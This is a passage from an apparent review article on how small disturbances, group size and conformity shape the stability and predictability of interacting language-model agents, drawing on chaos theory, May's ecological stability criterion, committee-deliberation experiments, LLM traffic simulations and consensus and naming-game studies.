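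The growth in this example can't continue forever. For instance, an error rate can't exceed 100%. A linear analysis shows whether a small disturbance starts to grow, but not where the system ends up.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Away from a fixed point, the growth factor may change from round to round. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of growth over a long time. If *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distance between two trajectories that start extremely close together, then

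*λ* = lim<sub>*t*→∞</sub> (1/*t*) ln(*d*<sub>*t*</sub>/*d*<sub>0</sub>), with *d*<sub>0</sub> vanishingly small.

Trajectories separate when the exponent is positive and come together when it is negative. In the linear example, the exponent is ln 1.10 ≈ 0.095 with 12 neighbours and ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29 with 5 neighbours. For the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), where the gap doubles on average at each step, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

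Random choices complicate the comparison. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues explain in *Predictability*, a review of the physics of forecasting, that one can compare two runs with the same random choices or with different ones, and that the two methods may give very different results. For AI agents, using the same random choices isolates the effect of the disturbance, while using different ones gives a better idea of how well anyone could forecast a real run.

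The exponent also gives a forecast horizon. If the gap between the forecast and reality grows as *d*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*λt*</sup>, the forecast is useful until the gap reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting *d*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*λT*</sup> = Δ and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln(Δ/*d*<sub>0</sub>) / *λ*.

With 12 neighbours, an initial error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.5, the horizon is ln 50 / 0.0953, or about 41 rounds. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by only ln 1,000 / 0.0953, or about 72 rounds. A small reduction in feedback can also extend it substantially. Reducing each agent's neighbours from 12 to 11 lowers the growth factor to 1.05 and nearly doubles the original horizon, to about 80 rounds.

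Boffetta and colleagues call this formula "too naive" for realistic systems, partly because the growth rate fluctuates. They illustrate this with the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below. In one setting, the horizon averaged 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of about 1.8. In another, where the growth rate varied much more, it averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the average was a poor guide to the horizon of any particular forecast.

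The formula also assumes that errors are tiny, and larger ones can grow differently. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of a small asteroid that moves chaotically among planets. Because the asteroid's gravity pulls very slightly on the planets, they all form one chaotic system with one positive exponent. We can predict the planets' motion for a very long time, but the formula, taken literally, would make them as hard to forecast as the asteroid. In a population of agents, the overall error rate might likewise be predictable for much longer than individual messages are.

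The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which *Predictability in the large* introduced, deals with errors of a realistic size. To calculate it, researchers measure the average time *τ* in which a gap of size *δ* grows to *r* times that size, often with *r* = 2:

*λ*(*δ*) = ln *r* / *τ*

This seems well suited to language-model agents, because the smallest possible change to a text is a single character. Jaca and colleagues get around this limit by adding small disturbances to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, but an operator who can only send text to the model can't do this.

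### May's criterion for large random systems

In the linear example, every influence pushes in the same direction. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May considered large ecosystems in which species affect each other at random. His calculation suggested that more complex ecosystems tend to be less stable, contrary to what some prominent ecologists had argued.

His model has *S* species. Left alone, each would return to its normal numbers at a rate of 1. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the strength of the effect is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of *s*. When *S* is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

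*s*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With *s* = 0.1 and *C* = 0.1, the limit is 1/(*s*²*C*), or 1,000 species.

The square root appears because each species receives about *SC* influences, which are as likely to be positive as negative and so partly cancel. Their combined size is typically *s*√(*SC*) rather than *sSC*. In the linear example, giving each influence a random sign in a large random network would raise the limit from 10 neighbours to about 100, because 0.5 + 0.05√*k* reaches 1 when *k* = 100.

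Jacquet (2016) explains the criterion geometrically. May's model runs in continuous time, so it is stable only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The eigenvalues of a large random system fill a circle of radius *s*√(*SC*) in the complex plane, and the system is stable as long as the whole circle lies to the left of zero. Stronger self-regulation by the species moves the circle further left, while fewer or weaker interactions make it smaller.

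May also noticed that a system is more likely to be stable if it is divided into blocks. In one calculation, a system of 12 species with 15% of the possible links had almost no chance of being stable. When the same number of links connected species only within three separate blocks of four, the chance was 35%.

### What later ecologists corrected

*Complex systems in ecology* (Akjouj, 2024) identifies two main assumptions in May's argument: that the ecosystem is at an equilibrium in which every species survives, and that the interactions are complex enough to treat as random. The second assumption is unrealistic for many ecosystems because, for example, foxes benefit from rabbits but also harm them.

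*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) gives stability formulas for when the effects in each pair are related. The table applies these formulas to the same case as before, with *s* = 0.1, *C* = 0.1 and normally distributed strengths.

| How two linked species affect each other | Approximate limit on the number of species |
|---|---|
| One benefits and the other suffers (predator and prey) | 7,570 |
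| At random, as in May's model | 1,000 |
| Both benefit or both suffer, with equal probability | 370 |
| Both always benefit (mutualism) | 126 |

Predators and prey hold each other in check, because more foxes mean fewer rabbits, and fewer rabbits mean fewer foxes. Under mutualism nothing cancels, and the condition becomes

(*S* − 1)*C* · *m* < 1,

where *m* is the average strength of an interaction. This depends on the number of links and not its square root, as in the linear example.

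Surprisingly, they also found that predators and prey formed a less stable system when arranged in a realistic food web than when linked at random, and that having many weak interactions reduced stability. They acknowledge that the method applies only near an equilibrium, whereas natural systems probably operate far from one.

May's limit also assumes that each interaction stays equally strong when more species join. Hastings reports in *Stability of large complex systems* that if interaction strength scales reasonably with the size of the system, greater complexity makes the system more stable against disturbances to its state (Lyapunov stability) but less stable against changes to its rules (structural stability).

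Crossing May's line doesn't have to mean collapse, either. In *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability*, Calvo, Roig and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of 1,000 species with a nonlinear model. Just past a line like May's, the populations fluctuated chaotically but stayed within bounds. They grew without limit only when the interactions were more variable. The researchers then used data on human gut bacteria to estimate how close real communities are to the line, and found that healthy people's communities tended to be closer to it than those of people with conditions such as Crohn's disease. If the estimate is right, more stability isn't always healthier. But it relies on the assumption that correlations between species come from their interactions, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared response to the environment could produce similar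 correlations.

### Why the criterion does not transfer to AI agents

Allesina and Tang say that their results apply to any system of differential equations at an equilibrium, so the mathematics isn't limited to ecology. But an open-ended population of agents may never reach an equilibrium, so we can't conclude that a population of 10,000 must be unstable just by putting that number into May's formula.

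Stability may also depend on how many others each agent interacts with, rather than on the total number of agents. In May's formula, *S* matters only in the product *SC*, which is roughly the number of links per species. An agent can read a limited number of messages in a round, which limits *SC*. If each of 10,000 agents reads messages from 20 others, *SC* is 20, and the system is stable as long as *s* is below about 0.22. The threshold is the same for a million agents with 20 neighbours each.

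On the other hand, the influences may cancel much less than May's formula assumes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors may add up, as the influences do in the mutualism case, where the limit in the table is about an eighth of May's.

The formula also needs a single number, *s*, for the strength of an interaction. An agent's response to a message depends on the wording and on what the agent has already read, so it may ignore a hundred messages and then change its whole plan because of one sentence. Agents may also change which other agents they respond to during the run. Any realistic value of *s* would have to come from experiments that alter one agent's messages and measure how the others respond.

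## Do small disturbances grow when agents respond to one another?

Small disturbances often grow when AI agents respond to one another, but they can also fade. Some conversations drift towards the same few patterns however they begin. The most direct evidence of growth comes from small committees of agents, because researchers can run the same committee many times and change only one thing.

### Committees that differ only in wording

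In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) gave committees of five agents 20 rounds to choose among three policy options. The study used 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table showing the committee's current position and up to 15 earlier arguments. It then wrote its own argument and divided its support among the options.

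A language model's output usually varies from run to run, which would hide the effect of a small change. The researchers therefore ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics processor, made it choose the most probable token every time, and fixed all other sources of randomness. Exact reruns then produced identical output. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten paraphrases written by an AI, and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

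To see whether the 20 runs drifted apart, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each run and compared the averages. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is the average preference in run *i* after round *t*, the divergence is

*D*(*t*) = the mean of |*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*)| over all pairs of runs.

For example, a committee that splits its support 60/30/10 is at a distance of 0.14 from one that splits it 50/40/10. Two committees that unanimously back different options are 1.41 apart, the maximum. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of *D*(*t*) over rounds 3 to 20. A positive slope means the runs moved apart.

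The slope was positive in nearly all 12 scenarios, and changing the wording often altered the final decision. Shimao and colleagues measure this fragility as the share of versions that didn't lead to the most common recommendation. At a fragility of 0.6, the most common recommendation appears in 8 of the 20 versions.

Some of this fragility does not come from discussion, since a single model can also be sensitive to wording. But when the same agents judged each case once and independently, their decisions usually depended less on the wording, especially in several of the most fragile scenarios. On average, discussion seems to have magnified differences that were already present.

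The experiment doesn't show how far one brief disturbance would spread. The agents reread the scenario in every round, so the altered wording kept influencing them until the end. A lasting influence like this can make committees diverge even if the agents don't amplify it. A better test would change the wording for one round, restore it, and check whether the committees kept diverging.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests how the same change in wording affects an agent with and without a responsive partner. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The experimenters rewrote a plain description of the agent's persona in a more descriptive style and measured how much its rate of cooperation changed. For GPT-5.2, the sensitivity score nearly tripled, from 0.271 against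 fixed opponents to 0.752 against another language model. But interaction could also reduce the sensitivity.

### Commercial models at temperature 0

A model's temperature setting controls how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible next tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so many users expect the same question to produce the same answer. Shimao and colleagues tested this expectation by running identical committees about 20 times each on one of the health scenarios.

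The uniform committees consisted of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, while the mixed ones combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the committees with roles, one agent chaired and the others represented welfare, rights, equity and security.

| Committee | Slope per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| Uniform, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
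| Mixed, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention. Round 3 to round 20 is 17 steps, so a slope of 0.0947 multiplies the divergence by e<sup>0.0947 × 17</sup>, or about 5, and a slope of 0.0221 multiplies it by e<sup>0.0221 × 17</sup>, or about 1.5. The divergence doubles about every 7 rounds at the first slope and about every 31 rounds at the second, which is longer than the whole discussion.

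These slopes are weaker evidence of amplification than they look, because commercial systems add a little new variation in every round, and the runs would drift apart even if the agents never magnified it. If each committee's average preference took random steps of the same typical size, the divergence would grow with the square root of time, and the same fitting method would give a slope of about 0.051. The slopes for both committees with roles are close to that value, and only the slope for the mixed committee without roles is well above it. Shimao and colleagues also regard these reruns as weaker evidence of growth than the deterministic experiment. But the reruns show that temperature 0 doesn't make a committee's behaviour repeatable.

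Adding roles increased the slope in the uniform committee but reduced it in the mixed one. The chair's role, which was to draw the discussion together, often had the largest effect. Removing it reduced the slope in all five scenarios where the researchers tried it, and in the health scenario it reduced the slope more than removing any other role did.

Shortening the agents' memory also reduced the slope. It fell in all four scenarios tested when agents saw only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, and in both scenarios where they saw just one. This is the most useful clue about the mechanism, because old arguments carry differences from one round into the next. But shorter memory did not always stop the divergence, and it might deprive the committee of information it needs.

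Shimao and colleagues call their slope an operational index of instability. They do not claim that it shows mathematical chaos or that all committees are unstable. A Lyapunov exponent describes how tiny gaps grow over a long time, whereas their slope covers 18 rounds, starts from differences that are already noticeable, and tracks only the committee's average preference.

### Where conversations settle

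Other experiments have found disturbances that fade. *ValueFlow* (2026) altered the values expressed by five agents at the start of an exchange and followed the effect through later rounds. In the same network, the change faded slowly for values on which individual agents were easily influenced and disappeared quickly for values on which they were hard to influence.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where conversations end up. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics in pairs, for 20 turns each, first with a copy of themselves and then with a different model. They converted every reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic.

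Debates between copies of one model began in roughly the same region but moved towards an area typical of that model. To check whether these areas were distinct, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The ratio was above 1 for every model and ranged from 1.5 to 4.1. The pattern held when they removed the assigned sides and when they repeated some debates with different random seeds.

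When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. The influence was often uneven. Claude Haiku moved only about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

Ko and Geiping are right to call these areas only "attractor-like", because they did not push a conversation out of its area to see whether it returned, and 20 turns are too few to show that it would stay there. They also subtracted the topic average, which removes much of the difference between topics before the comparison. Still, in their results, knowing which models are talking helps predict how the conversation will sound.

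*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar limit on opinions. Its model gives each agent a hidden "anchor", an internal belief that keeps pulling on its answers. The groups settled on positions within the range of their members' anchors. If the anchors for some probability ran from 30% to 70%, for example, the group's estimate would end up in that range. That would rule out extreme outcomes but leave plenty of room for two runs to reach different decisions.

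### How runs can diverge and still settle

The majority rule from the previous section, in which every agent asks three others and adopts the most common answer, shows how both results can be true. Populations that start at 49% and 51% "yes", on opposite sides of the tipping point, end up almost 100 percentage points apart, but each settles into a stable state.

Growth can also be temporary. If the two populations start at 60% and 62%, the gap more than doubles in three rounds, to about 4.5 percentage points. It then shrinks to 0.2 points by the sixth round, because both populations are approaching a unanimous "yes". A researcher who stopped after three rounds would measure a clearly positive slope, even though the gap soon vanishes. The slopes measured in 20-round committees could also reflect temporary growth.

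The experiments also differed in what they measured, since Shimao and colleagues tracked which option a committee preferred, while Ko and Geiping mainly tracked how the models wrote. Agents can come to write alike without agreeing. In the debates, Grok 4.1 grew more similar to its partners in the numerical representation but kept its strong stance. An operator might therefore be able to predict the style of a discussion without being able to predict its decision.

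A system can be drawn into one region while nearby trajectories inside it keep diverging. This happens in a chaotic attractor, and a simple feedback loop built from a language model can have one.

### Chaos in a model that reads its own output

Normally, a language model chooses one token, adds it to the text and continues. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) instead fed back a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. Jones kept the prompt fixed and replaced the same single input at every step, so the state of the smallest model's loop was a list of 896 numbers. He could make arbitrarily small changes to that list, which let him estimate Lyapunov exponents directly.

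If *e*<sub>*k*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents token *k*, and *z*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the score the model gives that token after reading the input *x*, the rule is

*F*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, where *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is proportional to e<sup>*z*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*)/*T*</sup>

and *T* is the temperature. In the smallest model, a tiny change in the input is multiplied at each step by

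(1/*T*) × *C* × *J*.

Here *J* measures how strongly the model's final internal state responds to its input. *C* measures how much the competing tokens differ, and it is large when several very different tokens are reasonably likely to be chosen.

At very high temperatures, 1/*T* is so small that every disturbance shrinks, and Jones proved that the loop always settles into a single state. At low temperatures, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, so *C* is almost zero and a small change in the input has little effect. Chaos appeared between these extremes. In four long sweeps of different models, the chaotic temperatures lay between about 0.6 and 1.9, interrupted by ranges where the text repeated. The loop blends the tokens instead of drawing one at random, so raising the temperature doesn't add randomness.

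The low-temperature argument fails when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change can then switch which one the model picks. This can also happen in ordinary text, where a small internal change is invisible until it changes a word. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes an experiment that slightly alters a model's internal numbers to find where a committee's transcript first changes. Later turns reuse the stored messages, so comparing only the final answers would not show where the difference began.

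Jones found a clear case of attraction and divergence occurring together. At one setting, 498 of 512 trajectories approached the same bounded set of states, while the other 14 ended in a four-step cycle. On the bounded set the exponent was 0.274 per step, so a tiny gap between two trajectories would double about every two and a half steps. An observer could predict roughly where the loop would be, but could predict its exact state only for a short time.

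A loop can be chaotic even when its text looks perfectly regular. In 65 of 182 chaotic settings along one range of temperatures, the most probable token followed an exact repeating pattern for all 2,000 steps, although the underlying probabilities never settled into a cycle.

Rounding errors were enough to separate chaotic runs. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when they handle other requests at the same time, which slightly changes the result. When Jones changed only which requests were processed together, using high-precision calculations, runs separated noticeably in 190 of 192 chaotic loops but stayed together in 182 of 192 periodic loops. At the lower precision common in practice, runs separated within a step or two in almost all the loops.

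He also connected two copies of the loop, so that each received a share *c* of the other's output. This multiplies a small difference between them by an extra factor of 1 − 2*c* at each step. The copies can stay in agreement if

(1 − 2*c*) e<sup>*λ*</sup> < 1,

where *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent of one loop. With an exponent of 0.274, a share of about 12% is enough. The copies then match each other while their common path remains chaotic, so agreement between agents doesn't make them predictable. In practice, whether a pair locked together also depended on where it started and how long Jones watched.

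Jones's measurements are good evidence that feedback through a language model can be chaotic, but they don't show that a committee or a population of agents is chaotic. The loops he studied are not agents, and they differ from ordinary text generation, in which the context grows. He measured the chaos over a limited number of steps and did not prove it mathematically. He found no sign that chaos in the loop made a model's ordinary answers less accurate.

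### Traffic jams among AI drivers

Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated agents that influence each other through physical movement. They placed 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long, as in a 2008 experiment in which human drivers created traffic jams without any obstacle. Every half second, a language model (GLM-4-Flash) adjusted each car's target speed. The model received the car's speed, the gap ahead and the last five seconds of data, but could not communicate with the other cars. Separate software braked when cars came too close.

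With the language models in control, the cars repeatedly slowed and sped up, and their speeds had a standard deviation of 2.12 metres per second. The standard deviation was below 0.001 when a standard driving formula controlled all the cars. The average speed was also lower with the language models, at 5.44 metres per second compared with 7.81.

The jams began with very small differences in the models' target speeds. Half a second into runs where all the cars started alike, these speeds differed by only about 0.06 metres per second. Qi and Guan propose that such differences gradually narrowed the gaps between cars until one car had to brake hard, forcing those behind it to brake too. In the run they traced in detail, one gap shrank from 5.83 to 4.35 metres in 5.4 seconds before the first hard braking.

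This growth differs from that in the linear example in the previous section. In smooth traffic, a car driven by the standard formula passes on only about 18% of a slow fluctuation in the speed of the car ahead, so small disturbances die out quickly. But the language models kept creating new disturbances, and once a gap had shrunk far enough, it triggered a much stronger response, so an analysis of tiny disturbances around smooth traffic would have missed the danger.

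Random jolts to cars without language models produced far less variation, with a standard deviation of 0.157 metres per second. Lowering the models' temperature from 0.6 to 0.1 reduced the standard deviation only from 2.12 to 1.97. So the models' decisions seem to cause variation because of how they respond to traffic, not just because they are noisy.

The role of the braking software is less certain. When Qi and Guan cut the safety software to a minimum, the variation rose from 2.11 to 3.00. Hard braking may carry a jam backwards, but the safety software as a whole seems to have limited the variation. Qi and Guan did not test requiring all the models to choose the same target speed, and they used only one language model.

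The outcome was hardest to predict near the point where jams became likely. When language models drove 5 of the 22 cars, traffic kept flowing in 5 of 11 runs and became congested in the rest. When they drove 6 cars, traffic became congested in all 10 runs. With only 10 cars on the track, traffic flowed freely even when language models drove all of them. Traffic also became more stable when Qi and Guan doubled both the number of cars and the length of the track.

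## How does the number of agents change what the group does?

Adding agents can make a group less likely to agree or make its choice almost certain. Much depends on whether the extra agents change what each agent reads. Two research teams have varied group size while keeping the task the same. In one experiment every agent saw everyone else's choice, while in the other the agents met in pairs and knew nothing about the rest of the group.

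### Choosing between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (first preprint 2024, published in *Science Advances* 2026), gave groups of agents a choice with no right answer. Half the agents started with opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree.

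Language models are often biased toward one label over another, and the bias toward "yes" over "no" is especially strong. The researchers therefore used letters as labels and kept swapping them at random, so that any remaining bias cancelled out.

Let *m* be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

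*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how closely agents follow the majority. At *β* = 0 each choice is a coin toss, and at very large *β* an agent always joins the larger side.

The curve fitted nine of the ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities. Statisticians routinely use this curve, the logistic curve, for choices between two options, so the good fit is not very remarkable. But when the curve fits, a single measured number is enough to work out what a group will do.

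### When a majority holds

Suppose that 75% of a group supports the first opinion, so *m* = 0.5. If *β* = 0.9, the next agent to choose has a 71% chance of picking that opinion. This is less than 75%, so the majority tends to shrink. If *β* = 1.5, the chance is 82%, so the majority tends to grow.

The group settles when the majority wins new choices at exactly the rate that keeps its share constant. The share with the first opinion is (1 + *m*)/2, and setting this equal to *P*(*m*) gives

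*m* = tanh(*βm*).

This is an example of mean-field theory, which replaces the separate influences on an agent with their average. It suits this experiment well because every agent sees the whole group.

For *β* = 0.9, the only solution is *m* = 0, because tanh(0.9*m*) is closer to zero than any other *m* is, so neither opinion can keep a lead. For *β* = 1.5, zero is still a solution, but there are two more at about 0.86 and −0.86. Starting with *m* = 0.5 and applying tanh(1.5*m*) repeatedly gives 0.64, 0.74, 0.80, 0.84 and eventually 0.86. At 0.86, 93% of the agents hold one opinion and 7% hold the other.

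The change happens at *β* = 1. Close to an even split, a small lead is multiplied by about e<sup>*β*−1</sup> in the time each agent takes to choose once on average. The factor is 1.65 for *β* = 1.5 and 0.90 for *β* = 0.9. So when *β* is above 1, the even split is a tipping point between two basins of attraction, as it was in the majority rule where each agent asks three others. An observer can then predict that a large majority will form, but not which letter will win, because the letters are interchangeable and the group starts evenly split.

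Physicists use the same equation for magnets. In the Curie–Weiss model of a ferromagnet such as iron, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others, while heat jostles it at random. The majority force corresponds to the inverse of the temperature. Above a critical temperature, a piece of iron has no overall magnetism, and as it cools below it, most of its atoms start to point the same way.

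### Why larger groups stopped agreeing

A 93% majority is not a consensus. In a group of 20, it leaves only one or two dissenters, and chance will soon bring them round. In a group of 1,000 it leaves about 70, and they are very unlikely all to switch before someone else defects. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group reaches full agreement quickly only if

*β* > ½ ln *N*,

where *N* is the number of agents. This is roughly the point where the expected number of dissenters falls to one. Above it, the time needed to agree grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never gets there.

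Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the measured force weakened as the group grew. A model's limit is the group size at which the measured force equals the force required.

| Model | Estimated limit for full agreement | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 agents | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | around 1,000 agents | 3.5 |
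| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reached at 1,000 agents | above 3.5, if there is a limit |

Models with higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning generally had higher limits. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is rough because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the true limit may be higher.

A group of 80 GPT-4o agents at its limit has about one dissenter, so if it grows slightly larger, it loses only its unanimity. A clear majority can survive well past that size as long as *β* stays above 1. For some of the weaker models, however, *β* fell below 1 in larger groups, where the theory predicts no lasting majority.

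It is unclear why the force weakens, but poor counting doesn't seem to be the reason. GPT-4 Turbo follows majorities far more closely than GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet it was right less often (75% of the time, compared with 80%) when the researchers asked both models for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the social wording of the prompt matters. Llama 3 70B's response curve looked very different with two of the five wordings they tried, so its limit of 30 may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

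None of these models is newer than June 2024. More recent measurements of the majority force come mostly from groups of 50 and don't show how large a group of current models can grow before it stops agreeing.

### A stable majority for the less popular option

Those newer measurements come from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 100 pairs of opinions such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism". This time they kept the models' preferences, which add a bias *h* to the curve:

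*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

With *β* = 1.5 and *h* = 0.1, an agent picks the first option 57% of the time when the others are evenly split, so it mildly prefers that option. If more than about 34% of a large group starts with the first option, that option ends up with 95% support. If fewer do, it ends up with 12%, and the group settles on the option its members like less. Both outcomes are stable against small disturbances.

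A strong enough bias removes the unpopular outcome. It can persist only if *β* is above 1 and the size of the bias is below

*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.14 for *β* = 1.5 and 0.43 for *β* = 3. Agents that follow the majority more closely can therefore get stuck with an option they dislike more.

In one test, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, they consistently settled on self-identification. When only 30% started with that option, the runs were split between the two outcomes, and when 10% did, nearly all runs ended with biological sex classification. The same model always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it at the start.

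According to the fitted values of *β* and *h*, groups could get stuck on the less favoured side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. The researchers then tested the theory by starting groups with about 95% of agents on the less favoured side. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which the group stayed on that side from those for which it moved to the favoured side.

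De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that a group has departed from the choice it would make from an even start. The term does not imply that the choice from an even start is better by human standards, a question that hardly applies when the options are cats and dogs.

In a finite group, a majority for the less favoured option can still break up by chance, which is why physicists call such a state metastable. In the ferromagnet model, the expected time before this happens grows exponentially with the number of members. A temporary minority of agents that never change their choice can also push a group into such a state.

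### A naming game played in pairs

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) has agents play a naming game, which researchers have long used to study how a population comes to share a word. Agents never see the whole group. Two meet at random, and each names one of two words at the same time. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and doesn't mention the larger population.

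Each agent remembers its last five meetings. A memory state is the list of words it said and heard in them:

*M* = {*a*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, …}

where *a* stands for its own words and *b* for its partners'. A meeting can go four ways with two words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states, including the empty memory that every agent starts with.

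Flint and colleagues gave a language model each of these memories and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. They could then simulate a population by looking up the probabilities in a table instead of running the model at every step. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the populations ranged from two agents to a million. The largest populations were therefore simulated from the recorded probabilities. When Flint and colleagues compared these simulations with live models, the two behaved very similarly.

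For an extremely large population, they followed the share *x*<sub>*k*</sub> of agents in each memory state *k*:

d*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*)

Here *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The sum counts the agents that arrive in state *k*, and the term −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> counts those that leave. Because partners meet at random, a meeting between states *i* and *j* has probability *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>. This would not hold if each agent dealt only with a few fixed neighbours.

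This is a complete stability analysis of a population built from language models, and it works because the agents are simple. With ten words instead of two, each agent would have about 10 billion memory states. An agent with thousands of words of free text in its memory has far too many states to tabulate.

### How interaction changes a bias

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had already shown, using the naming game, that a group can develop a bias its members lack individually. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can also magnify or reverse a bias. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words, chosen because language models tend to be biased about them.

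A simplified game shows how one mechanism can do all three. Suppose that each agent remembers only the last two words it heard. If both were A it says A, if both were B it says B, and if it heard one of each it says A 60% of the time. When a share *p* of the words in one round are A, the share in the next round is about

*p*² + 0.6 · 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is more than *p* unless *p* is 0 or 1. A large population therefore ends up saying A even if new agents, with their empty memories, choose evenly between the words. If new agents prefer A, the game magnifies their bias. If only 40% of them say A at first, the share still passes 50% within three rounds, and the population ends up saying A. The outcome depends on how agents respond to mixed experience, which a test with an empty memory cannot measure.

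The real models had more complicated memories, but the results were similar. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of 24 favoured "African". Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so tests on groups of up to five would have missed the reversal.

Groups also reached different results when their agents had similar individual preferences. Agents built on all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but the QwQ and Phi groups converged on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

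### Why larger groups became more predictable

For GPT-4o and the word pair "White" and "African", 59.9% of runs ended with "African" in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of 10, 98.1% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. With every model and every pair of words, larger groups converged on the same word more often.

This happens because random choices average out in a larger group. In the simplified game, the rule pushes the share of A up by about 5 percentage points a round when the group is evenly split. If 10 agents each choose at random, the share typically varies by about 16 points, so a few chance choices can send the group to B despite the push. With 10,000 agents, the share varies by only about half a point, so the push moves the group to A.

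A large group can thus be easier to forecast than a small one, even though it has far more possible interactions. But the forecaster needs either the group equation or experience with large enough groups. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". The certain outcome can also be one that no member favours alone, as happened in the Llama groups.

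Flint and colleagues also checked the stability of both unanimous states in the group equation. For most models and pairs, either both states were stable or only the more popular one was. When both are stable, large groups always reach the same one, because agents with empty memories start in its basin of attraction. A population with a different history could presumably remain in the other state, much like the groups of Gemma agents that started with a lopsided majority.

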